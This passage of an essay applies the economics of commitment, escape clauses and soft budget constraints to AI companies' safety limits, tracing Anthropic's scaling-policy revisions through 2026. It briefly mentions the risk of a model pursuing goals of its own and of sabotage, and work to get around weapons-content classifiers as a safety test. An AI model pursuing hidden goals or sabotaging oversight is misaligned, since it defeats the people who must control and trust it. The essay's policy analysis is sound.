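Suppose θ is 1 in a normal year and 1.5 in an emergency. If β is 0.5, she weighs the present against the future at 2 to 1 (1 divided by 0.5) in a normal year, which is more than the 1.5 to 1 she would have chosen for an emergency when making her plan. She wants to spend so much in normal years that her desire to spend is very weak evidence of an emergency. Amador and colleagues find that she should then spend the same amount in both kinds of year. If β is 0.9, she weighs the present at only about 1.1 to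 1 in a normal year, and it is worth letting her spend more in emergencies.

In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the paper's results. Even with only two possible levels of need, the best arrangement may require the saver to throw some money away. With a continuous range, it may require this when her need is greatest. An early withdrawal fee could work this way, because she may be willing to pay it for a roof but not for a coat.

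The same reasoning helps determine how much discretion Alder's executives should have. If they want to launch so badly that they would call any threshold misplaced, their calling this one misplaced is not evidence that it is, and they should have no discretion. If they have sometimes defended limits that cost the company money, their judgment deserves more weight. The counterpart to the saver's minimum is a basic set of safeguards that executives can add to but that no internal argument can reduce.

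Amador and colleagues point out that the dilemma goes away if an outsider can observe and verify the new information. The saver could then sign a contract that releases her money only when the roof leaks. They also apply their analysis to people whose consumption harms others. A company whose actions harm others needs some outside constraint even if it has perfect self-control, because it would choose too little caution from the start.

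### What makes an escape clause work

Outsiders can often pay to verify a claim. Halac and Yared (2016) study a case of this in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*. A manager knows better than headquarters how much her division needs, but she always wants to spend more than headquarters would like. Headquarters can pay for an audit that reveals how much the division needs.

They find that if audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The manager can spend what she likes up to the threshold. If she needs a good deal more, she can ask for an audit and receive whatever amount is justified. The audits let headquarters respond to real needs and stop managers with ordinary needs from pretending to have extraordinary ones. But auditing everyone is never worthwhile, however cheap the audits are.

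When audits cost more, headquarters may do better to audit only medium-sized requests and approve the largest without checking. This works only if headquarters can stick to decisions that look wasteful afterwards. If it can't, a threshold with an escape clause is again the best way to use audits. World trade rules have a similar form. In Beshkar and Bond's *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (2017), governments can set any tariff below an agreed cap, but must have their circumstances verified before exceeding it.

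Suppose there is a 30% chance that Alder's threshold is misplaced, and an independent check costing 5 would show whether it is. Alder promises that if it is unready, it will order the check and stop unless the check finds the threshold misplaced. The expected cost of being unready is then 5 plus 70% of 100, or 75. The team is still worth hiring, because 40% of 75 is 30.

| Type of limit | Average total cost |
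|---|---|
| Hard limit with no exceptions | 20 + 10% × 100 = 30 |
| Hard limit with a checked escape clause | 20 + 10% × 75 = 27.5 |
| Soft limit | 50% × 70% × 150 = 52.5 |

The escape clause lowers the cost by only 2.5 compared with the hard limit, because a company that has prepared rarely needs it. But if Alder runs the check itself and always finds in its own favour, the limit is soft and the cost rises to 52.5. Adding an escape clause is therefore not worth the risk unless the check is genuine. Halac and Yared assume that the audit is perfect and that headquarters carries it out, and neither assumption holds when a company assesses its own excuses.

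The wording of the clause matters too. Halac and Yared give the example of Germany, which until 2010 could depart from its fiscal rule if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". A finance minister could probably have cited one in most recessions. The replacement clause required a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control that had a major effect on its finances. Parliament had to approve the exception, along with a plan for paying off the extra debt.

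Using an escape clause should also carry a penalty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that otherwise countries will use it all the time. Under the main escape clause in world trade rules, a country that protects one of its industries has to compensate the exporters it hurts, for instance by lowering another trade barrier, or accept equivalent retaliation. If the penalty is too harsh, a country in serious trouble will abandon the whole agreement. If it is about right, the country accepts it, protects its industry for a while and then returns to the rules with its reputation intact.

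The burden of using an escape clause has to be compared with that of other ways out of the commitment. Rosendorff and Milner note that governments often use anti-dumping laws instead, which let them restrict imports by alleging unfair pricing, without paying compensation. An AI company has an even easier alternative, because it can usually rewrite its policy. If Alder's escape clause required an expensive outside check but a revision required only a board meeting, Alder would have little reason to use the clause.

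Rosendorff and Milner find that escape clauses are most useful when countries are unsure what pressures they will face, and that they make agreements easier to reach. The same may be true of AI companies. If a safety limit allowed no exceptions, a cautious board might refuse to adopt it, or might set the threshold so high that no model would reach it.

But even a well-designed clause can go wrong if people expect the company to use it often. In Obstfeld's model, a government can devalue its currency in a crisis, but it suffers a political penalty for doing so. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages to make up for the higher prices it will bring. Higher wages cause unemployment, which makes the government more willing to devalue. In one of his examples, the government devalues in either about 13% or about 45% of periods under the same penalty, depending on what workers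 expect. His measure of the damage to society is 1.90 in the first case, 2.65 in the second, and 2.16 if the government never devalues, so the escape clause could turn out better or worse than a rigid rule.

AI companies could get stuck in a similar way. Suppose a company that goes ahead unready faces a penalty of 90 if it is the only one, because it looks reckless, but only 10 if most of its rivals do the same. If each company expects the others to prepare, it would rather stop than face 90 plus 15, so it hires a safeguards team. If each expects the others not to prepare, it plans to go ahead and face 10 plus 15, so no company hires a team. Either expectation turns out to be correct, even though the limits and penalties are the same in both cases.

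### How to tell learning from softness

When a company loosens a safety limit, outsiders must judge whether it has learned something or just found the limit inconvenient. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that a promise its maker can undo is credible only if some audience can punish the maker for breaking it. But a good audience also excuses justified breaches. Every year from 1973, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply, and it regularly missed. It explained each miss to bankers, unions, employers and academic economists, who understood the reasons, and its reputation didn't suffer. A record of missed targets is therefore weak evidence that a limit is not binding.

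Lohmann also argues that experts can tell a good excuse from a bad one but usually have little power to punish, while voters have that power but don't follow the details. Much the same is probably true of AI policies, since few customers will read a company's log of revisions. Simple questions that non-experts could ask would help.

A company's own explanation for changing its safety limit won't settle whether the limit should be believed. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that an AI developer's statements of commitment can't by themselves show that it intends to behave ethically. One has to ask how much a company gives up to send a signal, and how easily it could send the signal without behaving as the signal implies. The theory suggests five questions about a change in a limit, with answers that are harder to fake than an explanation. Suppose Alder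 has raised its threshold from 60 to 70.

**Did Alder change the threshold before it began to restrict the company?** If no model scores anywhere near 60, Alder gains little from raising the threshold, so it probably doubts the test. If its new model has just scored 64, it gains a lot. Obstfeld makes a similar point about governments, which may choose a worse rule if they already know what the next few years will bring. AI companies can often forecast their models' scores, so the change should come well before the model. A late change may still be honest, because a company may discover that a test is flawed only when it starts relying on it.

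**Did the change rest on new evidence?** The evidence should be something Alder didn't know when it chose 60, and it should bear on how dangerous the model is. A study showing that novices with a model scoring 65 do no better in the laboratory would count. News that a rival will launch next week would not, although it may be a reason to use an escape clause. A company that is learning should also sometimes find that a threshold was too lenient, so if its past changes have all loosened limits, something other than new evidence is probably driving them.

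**Who approved it?** The best approver understands the evidence and doesn't gain from the launch, but doesn't have to be especially principled. Lohmann says Germany's regional governments protected the Bundesbank from interference largely because they wanted to keep their power to appoint most of its council. The national government could still change the bank's structure, and did, but only after delays and some political damage. Alder's limit has no such protection if its chief executive can approve the new threshold in an afternoon.

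**Did Alder put something equally costly in its place?** Compensation in trade rests on the same idea. If Alder raises the threshold but spends as much as it saves on monitoring its users, a wish to save money does not explain the change well. Cost is only a rough guide, since a company can waste money on a useless safeguard, and a cheaper one is sometimes better. But a company that replaces a firm requirement with a promise to write a report has reduced its own burden, whatever its reasons.

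**Did Alder write the escape clause in advance?** If it did, its staff could account for the clause when deciding how much to prepare, and Alder's use of it gives them no new reason to expect other waivers. If Alder invents an exception on the day, that suggests it could invent another. The clause has to be specific, or it ends up like Germany's old one. But no company can foresee everything. Halac and Yared note in earlier work on government budgets that a constitution can't prescribe a policy for every contingency, and some discretion may be best.

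A change can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. For example, the timing of Anthropic's longer testing interval, just after a missed deadline, counts against it, but in its favour, the company had learned from experience with the shorter one.

Even an honest change can weaken a limit if the staff don't see the reasons for it. Suppose Alder raises its threshold because of an excellent study, but its managers notice only that the change came just before a launch. If this lowers their estimate of q from 40% to 30%, they will not hire the safeguards team for the next model.

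## Has expecting relief been shown to change behaviour?

In the Alder example, managers hired a safeguards team only if they thought the company was likely enough to enforce its limit. Economists have looked for the same behaviour in factories, town councils, national governments and corporate borrowers, all of which have decades of experience with limits that somebody might relax.

### Which Mongolian firms expected help

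Most studies of soft budget constraints count subsidies, which shows who received help but not who was relying on it. Anderson, Korsun and Murrell (2000), in *Which Enterprises (Believe They) Have Soft Budgets?*, asked managers what they expected. In mid-1996 they surveyed 249 Mongolian firms, about half of those in the country's large-enterprise privatisation programme. More than 99% of the firms they approached took part.

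The survey asked managers to suppose that bad luck in the market had cut their revenue so sharply that they might have to lay off workers. The managers then rated how much the government would help, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (replacing all the lost revenue). About 73% chose 0, although most of these firms would have had fairly soft budgets under socialism, less than six years earlier. The central government often still held shares in the firms that did expect help.

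| Who held shares in the firm | Firms expecting no help | Average share of lost revenue they expected the government to replace |
|---|---|---|
| No government | 81% | 7.5% |
| Local government | 72% | 13% |
| Central government | 53% | 24% |

An earlier government with quite different politics had made most of the decisions about shares. That makes it less likely that the state kept shares in exactly the firms it already meant to protect, in which case ownership would not be the cause. Anderson and colleagues also used a statistical model that allows for hidden factors affecting both ownership and expectations, and estimated that central ownership raised the chance of expecting help by 71 percentage points. The simple gap between the top and bottom rows of the table is only 28 points, so the size of the effect, though not its direction, depends heavily on the model.

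Local governments were much less able to rescue firms, because they couldn't borrow. The exception was Darhan, an industrial city that had overspent its 1995 budget by 54%, apparently with the central government's help. Ownership by Darhan had about as much effect on a firm's expectations as ownership by the central government. It seems that a supporter with a soft budget can lead the firms it supports to expect one too.

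This is good evidence about where expectations come from, but Anderson and colleagues didn't test whether the firms that expected help behaved differently. The question also described bad luck, so a manager could expect help in a bad year without expecting help after managing badly. Anderson, Lee and Murrell even found, in the related paper *Competition and Privatization Amidst Weak Institutions*, that firms with some remaining state ownership seemed more efficient than the others.

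### Swedish municipalities and their neighbours

Between 1979 and 1992, the Swedish government made 1,408 discretionary payments to local governments, about five per municipality. Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, estimates that moving from a hard budget constraint to a soft one, where a municipality could expect a bailout, led it to increase its debt by more than 20% on average. The increase equalled about 3.5% of its residents' total personal income.

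Nobody had asked the councils what they expected, so *An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints* (Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg, 2003), an earlier version of the research, inferred each council's expectations from past bailouts. It covers 286 municipalities and 1,697 bailouts from 1974 to 1992. It assumes that councils learn from experience, so a council that has received a bailout, or has seen nearby councils receive one, should think another is more likely. The researchers then checked whether councils with more reason to expect a bailout borrowed more.

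Being certain of a bailout raised a council's debt by 6–10%, compared with having no hope of one, when the chance of a bailout was predicted from the council's own history. The effect was about four times as large when the prediction used its neighbours' history instead.

These estimates differ, which is a little awkward because both are meant to measure the effect of expecting a bailout. Councils may have learned more from their neighbours' bailouts than from their own. But neighbouring towns also tend to suffer from the same factory closures, which could lead to bailouts in one town and borrowing in the next without changing anyone's expectations. A council's own history is also hard to interpret, because a council that has needed several bailouts may just be badly run or poor. The evidence that expectations affect borrowing is still reasonably strong, but the 20% figure is less certain.

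The terms of a bailout also seem to matter. Ellegård and a co-author studied 36 troubled Swedish municipalities that received grants on condition that they first tried to improve their finances. The researchers combined data from similar municipalities to estimate what would have happened without the grants, and found that the conditional bailouts did not weaken financial discipline. A council that has to make painful cuts before it gets any money has less reason to look forward to a bailout.

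### Europe's deficit limit

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact is closer to a self-imposed limit than the Swedish case, in which councils were hoping for somebody else's money. The governments that the pact restricts agreed to it, and their ministers vote on how to enforce it. Under its best-known rules, in force since the late 1990s, a country's budget deficit should not exceed 3% of GDP, and its public debt should be below 60% of GDP or falling towards that level.

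In November 2003, France and Germany were both over the deficit limit. The European Commission proposed moving to the next stage of enforcement, but the council of national ministers refused, which was a waiver in the terms used here. A revision followed in 2005, when the EU changed the Pact to take more account of recessions.

There was a decent argument for the change. Tax revenue falls in a recession and spending on benefits rises, so a government can break the 3% limit without acting irresponsibly, and cutting its budget then may make the recession worse. But the ministers came to accept this argument only when the limit was about to bind two of the largest members, and every minister voting could imagine their own country being next.

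It is hard to say how the decision affected later behaviour because, with only one such vote, there is no way to separate its effect from everything else that was happening to European budgets. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares each country's figures with the Pact's four main numerical rules. From 1998 to 2021, countries complied in just over half of all cases. Sweden and Denmark complied in two-thirds or more, and France and Italy in a third or less. But compliance was already patchy before 2003, and the later reforms brought no clear improvement overall.

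The tracker also does not account for the Pact's legal exceptions, so a miss is not always a breach. In 2020, for example, the EU activated a general escape clause because of the pandemic. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Compliance and enforcement*, the EU extended the clause until 2024.

A smaller change in the rules shows more clearly how governments respond to tolerance. From 2011, the EU treated a country as "broadly compliant" with two of the rules if it missed them by no more than 0.5% of GDP. Over the following years, the average shortfall among countries that missed these rules settled at around 0.5% of GDP. Governments seem to have treated the margin as part of their allowance. But the earlier shortfalls had been larger, so the margin may also have given the countries with the largest shortfalls a target they could reach. Financial markets were pressing many governments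 to cut their deficits at the time, so it is hard to know how much of the change the margin caused.

### Can a limit work if countries keep breaking it?

A government that narrowly misses a 3% target may still have borrowed less than it would have without one, so a 50% compliance rate doesn't necessarily mean the target failed. *The EU fiscal framework and national fiscal rules* (Lehtimäki and Kraemer, 2026) looked for this effect in 28 countries from 1990 to 2021. It compared yearly changes in budget balances between countries that were and weren't bound by the Pact, controlling for starting balance, debt, growth, unemployment and other factors.

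When a country was bound by the Pact, the yearly change in its budget balance was better by 0.7% of GDP. A deficit that would otherwise have stayed at 4% of GDP, for instance, would have fallen to 3.3%. Measured over ten years, the improvement was smaller, at about 0.2% of GDP a year. Lehtimäki and Kraemer suggest that one reason may be that governments found ways to live with the Pact without making lasting changes.

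The main weakness is that countries didn't come under the Pact at random. It took effect for all existing EU members at once, so much of the estimate comes from comparing members with countries that had not yet joined, and joining the EU changed much more than a country's budget rules. Lehtimäki and Kraemer also cite an analysis of 30 earlier studies, according to which such estimates can be badly biased because governments that want to control their deficits are more likely to adopt rules.

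The evidence on enforcement is mixed. Lehtimäki and Kraemer found that the EU's formal procedure for excessive deficits had no significant effect. They also describe work by De Jong and Gilbert, who found that countries under the procedure improved their balances by about 1% of GDP more than others did. So the Pact probably had some effect despite all the breaches, but it is less clear whether this came from the threat of punishment or from a well-known number that voters and lenders could check.

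Countries have a similar record with the rules they set for themselves. *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?* (Reuter, 2017) examined 51 such rules in 20 EU countries from 1995 to 2015 and found average compliance of around 50%. Compliance was better with rules written into coalition agreements, perhaps because a partner who feels cheated can bring down the government.

Automatic responses may help too. In 2012, 25 EU countries signed a treaty that provided for national mechanisms to start a correction when public finances went off course. In *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules*, Larch, Jankovics and Busse found that countries with better-designed mechanisms complied better. But these countries also tended to have more efficient governments, which might have kept to their budgets anyway.

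The EU adopted new fiscal rules in 2024, built around a spending limit for each country. The EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) surveyed the independent national bodies that monitor public finances, and just over a quarter thought their own country was likely to respect its 2026 limit fully.

### What politicians believed about their own limit

In 2009, Germany wrote a "debt brake" into its constitution that required its 16 states to balance their budgets from 2020, apart from the effects of booms and recessions. In 2011 and 2012, Heinemann, Janeba and colleagues surveyed members of all the state parliaments for *Fiscal Rules and Compliance Expectations* (2016). They asked which states the politicians expected to comply, and what they thought would happen to any that didn't. They received 639 replies, a response rate of 34%.

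Many of the politicians expected the courts to enforce the limit or other sanctions to follow, but a large share expected states in trouble to receive extra money or the constitution to be relaxed. Those who expected the toughest response were about 18 percentage points more likely to predict that a given state would comply than those who expected the softest. This fits the theory, but the same people answered both questions, so a generally pessimistic politician might have predicted both a soft response and non-compliance.

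Politicians were also more than 20 points more likely than outsiders to predict that their own state would comply. Heinemann and colleagues conclude that these insiders were overconfident, because they were more optimistic than outsiders even in the states with the worst prospects. If they had only been better informed about their state's finances, they should have been more pessimistic there. *Incumbency and Expectations of Fiscal Rule Compliance* (Heinemann, Janeba and Todtenhaupt, 2020), a follow-up that added surveys from 2014 and 2016, found that bad budget news made opposition politicians much less confident but had little effect on those in government.

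This evidence suggests that people responsible for keeping a limit may be poor judges of whether they will keep it, even when they answer honestly. It does not show what the states did with their budgets.

### Why a waived loan covenant can still discipline a borrower

Companies that borrow from banks usually agree to covenants, which are conditions such as keeping net worth above a stated amount. If a company breaks a covenant, the bank can demand its money back at once, but it seldom does. Most often it waives the breach or changes the terms.

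Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts*, studied a large sample of bank loans to American public companies and found that over 90% of the long-term loans were renegotiated before they were due to end. Financial distress was rarely the reason. More often, the borrower's prospects or the credit markets had changed. A high rate of revision is therefore weak evidence that a limit is soft.

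Breaking a covenant still has consequences. In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008), Chava and Roberts found that companies cut their investment sharply after breaking one. They compared companies that had just fallen below a covenant's threshold with others that had stayed just above it. Companies this close to the threshold should be otherwise similar, so the breach probably explains the difference in investment.

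This happens because a breach shifts bargaining power to the bank. Suppose a company has borrowed 100 million dollars and agreed to keep its net worth above 50 million. While its net worth is 52 million, the bank can't make it change its plans. At 48 million, the bank can demand repayment, which the company may be unable to afford. The bank would probably rather keep a good customer, so it offers a waiver if the company pays a higher interest rate and cancels a risky new factory. The company accepts, and anyone counting enforced covenants would record only that the bank had waived the breach.

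The company would have preferred to avoid this, so it has a reason to keep its net worth above 50 million even if it is certain of getting a waiver. Chava and Roberts's comparison looks at what companies do after a breach, so it doesn't measure how much this reason leads them to prepare beforehand. But it does show that a waiver can come with a penalty, like the moderate one that led Alder to hire its team but wasn't enough to make it stop.

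The bank can charge that price because it is a separate party with a legal right to its money. When an AI company's board waives one of the company's own limits, no separate party gains the power to ask for anything in return.

### A chemical industry code without sanctions

An industry that sets its own standards may have no such party either. The American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to commit to the programme's principles on health, safety and the environment. In the programme's early years, the association had no outside auditors and did not expel members for falling short.

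King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with those of other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there were signs that they improved more slowly. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others, and King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions. But companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in other ways that affected their emissions.

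The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, too early to show whether the requirement reduced emissions. These auditors mainly check that a company has procedures for managing its risks, and a company can have excellent procedures and still pollute as much as before.

### What carries over to AI companies

Responsible Care is probably the closest of these cases to a frontier safety policy, since the companies wrote the promises themselves and no outsider could penalise them for a breach. If Swedish councils learn from how the government treats their neighbours, an AI company's staff may also learn from waivers at rival companies, so one company's waiver could weaken limits at others. This is a guess, because the Swedish councils all depended on the same government, whereas each AI company decides on its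 own waivers.

Nobody could repeat the Swedish study with AI companies, because there are too few cases. The study drew on hundreds of municipalities and well over a thousand payments. Only twelve AI companies had frontier safety policies at the end of 2025, and few of their models have reached a threshold that required a costly response. There is also no equivalent of the covenant study's comparison of companies just above and just below a threshold. AI companies use different tests and thresholds, and the technology, the competition and often the policy itself will have changed between one model and the next.

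AI companies' preparation is also harder to measure than municipal debt. Councils report their debt in their accounts, but AI companies don't publish comparable figures for their spending on preparing safeguards. A town can pay off a 20% rise in debt over time, while one release with inadequate safeguards could do irreversible damage, so even a modest effect on preparation could matter a lot.

Expectations would be easier to study. A researcher could adapt the Mongolian question by asking staff at AI companies how likely their company would be to delay a release if a model reached a threshold and the safeguards were three months late. With only a few companies, the answers couldn't establish how much expectations affect preparation, but they would directly measure how likely staff think the limits are to hold. It would be worth asking people at rival companies the same question, because German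 politicians had much more faith in their own states than anyone else did.

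## What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause?

For 29 months, Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, and in November it delayed its next model anyway. The company has published nine dated versions of its policy, so outsiders can trace how this limit changed from beginning to end.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
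|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer interval between tests, wider escape clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes, two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard for company insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | End of the promise to pause, new roadmap and risk reports |
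| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More say for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Still the current version on 2 December 2026 |

### What Anthropic promised

In the first version, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2, for the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 in some detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely blank because it didn't yet know what such models would need. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes the company's promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing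 catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic later said it had hoped the promise would lead staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and so build them faster. It had also hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, and that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act as well. It recognised that it probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone, such as stopping misuse by a foreign state, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

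That last hope partly resembles a soft budget constraint. Anthropic hoped that governments would help with the safeguards it couldn't provide alone, much as Hungarian managers counted on the state to cover their financial shortfalls. But government help would have made Anthropic's promise easier to keep, whereas a rescue excuses a firm from keeping to its budget. Without that help, Anthropic would be left with a promise it had never expected to be able to keep by itself.

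### The changes of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted to several shortfalls besides the late tests mentioned earlier. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field, the company hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for, because it couldn't yet predict that far ahead with any confidence. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make its policy more flexible.

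Version 2.0 made it easier for Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in response to rivals. Williams and Freund explain that the first version's escape clause allowed this in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The new clause allowed it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could happen often in a close race. Anthropic said that in such a case it would also press the American government to act. All of its safeguards now depended in principle on what rivals did. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

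The May 2025 change was smaller but came at a more awkward moment. The ASL-3 security standard protects a model's weights from theft. Until then, it covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders under a state's control. Anthropic's security therefore no longer had to be able to stop, for example, an engineer acting on her own who has wide access and knows how to cover her tracks.

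Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. A company that will soon have to meet a security standard can improve its security or narrow the standard, and Anthropic did at least some narrowing. It called the revision minor. That may be fair, since a skilled insider is among the hardest thieves to stop and the standard was mainly meant for other attackers. But if so, Anthropic could have made the change a year earlier, when it had no model about to be released under the standard.

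Most of the evidence from ASL-3 is more encouraging. The first time the limit required something expensive, Anthropic did most of it on schedule. The company says that to comply, it developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help with weapons. It had them running in time and applied them even though it wasn't sure that its model had crossed the threshold. This is the company's own account, and it might have built something similar without a policy.

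### What version 3.0 removed

The February 2026 rewrite kept the ASL-3 protections as a commitment regardless of what rivals do, but turned almost everything more demanding into a recommendation for the whole industry. One example is security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, which Anthropic had planned to require of itself at the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now says that the company "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally", and that it "would strongly consider pausing" if a model looked too dangerous.

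Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had none. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. (A separate appendix covers these cases.)

Anthropic also dropped the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Under the old policy, if a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The new policy has only the higher threshold for AI research described earlier.

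### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic replaced the promise with a requirement to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. The company describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. It pledges to grade its own progress and to try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them.

The early results are decent. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched its planned research projects on ambitious forms of security. It also aimed to become better at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had only "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027, but it met the goal in October 2026 with an automated system. So a goal can motivate people without being binding. It helps that Anthropic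 chooses goals it thinks it can reach, and that nobody has to stop work if it misses one.

The risk reports are a bigger innovation. They cover models used only inside the company as well as those it sells, and Anthropic must explain in them why the benefits justify the risks. It must acknowledge when a risk is high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. At least 200 employees see the full text, so many people could blow the whistle if the public version were misleading.

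The later versions have mostly adjusted this system. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that the threshold for AI research means doubling overall AI progress, not each researcher's output. Doubling output doesn't necessarily double progress, so the threshold is harder to reach under this reading, and the company settled the ambiguity in its own favour. It also stated that it was still free to pause. Version 3.2 was stricter, letting the trust request an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the dates that reports cover and to the rules on redactions. The company didn't announce these changes for versions 3.1 to 3.3, so they probably arrived with version 3.4.

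### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic argued that its tests were much less decisive than it had expected. Its models already passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that better models are available by the time they finish. The company had kept erring on the side of caution, but it couldn't persuade rivals or governments to take expensive precautions when it wasn't sure how high the risk was.

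Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so Anthropic could not expect the help it had hoped for. Some of the later requirements looked impossible to meet without that help. RAND, an American research institute, had described a level of security that would stop attacks by the most capable states, and judged that no company could currently reach it. Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

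Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, likewise defended the change by saying that stopping alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

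This is a serious argument that pausing might do little good if rivals don't pause, but it doesn't show that rivals had forced Anthropic's choice. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". The argument also suits any company that would rather not stop, so it would be more persuasive from one that gained nothing by it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stressed a different problem. Because crossing a threshold could force the company to pause, its staff had a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed it. If the evidence is evenly balanced and a "yes" would mean losing several months of sales, staff will tend to find the evidence for "no" a little more convincing, and the public will get too rosy a picture. Without that consequence, they can report their doubts honestly. In an economic model by Aghion, Bolton and Fries, bank managers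 who expected to be dismissed if their bank needed a rescue hid its losses for much the same reason.

Anthropic had been in this position two weeks before version 3.0. It decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so in practice it did much of what the threshold would have required.

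Karnofsky also observed that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and that it had warned it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He thought people had been too quick to treat the promise as unbreakable.

### What the critics answered

Honest reports are also possible without removing the penalty if an outsider judges the evidence, as in the audited escape clauses that Halac and Yared studied. The company is tempted to say "no" because it both judges the evidence and bears the penalty, so outside review would remove most of the temptation. Anthropic wrote in its policy that no established organisations did this kind of review. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have helped create some, for instance by committing in advance to use them.

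Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came round to most of it. They think the company could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it on paper and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because they think being honest is better than keeping a commitment that nobody will follow. They also like the risk reports. But they think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases its most capable models. If the problem is that no company can stop alone without falling behind, they think Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that would make every company stop.

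They were less worried than other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. So some well-informed outsiders already doubted that this limit would hold, but the company still prepared for ASL-3 as if it mattered. That fits the middle case in the Alder example, where breaking a promise would hurt the company enough to make preparation worthwhile but not enough to make it stop. Williams and Freund argue that releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and that going ahead after a published report that admits a high risk won't cause the same reaction. If they are right, version 3.0 weakened the reason to prepare, even though few of the experts had expected a pause.

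The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic hopes to lead the industry in safety by being one of its leading companies, which also speeds up the race. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate", so he thinks it doesn't justify speeding up the race. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't.

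### What the change cost the company

The withdrawal damaged Anthropic's reputation among people who follow AI safety closely. Williams and Freund report that some of them lost trust in Anthropic's commitments generally, because the company had let people believe that a conditional promise was firm.

Nearly nine months later, on 18 November 2026, the Future of Life Institute issued the most public rebuke, a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. Their main complaint was that the company warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it. The signatories included the AI pioneer Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who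 want AI to develop faster.

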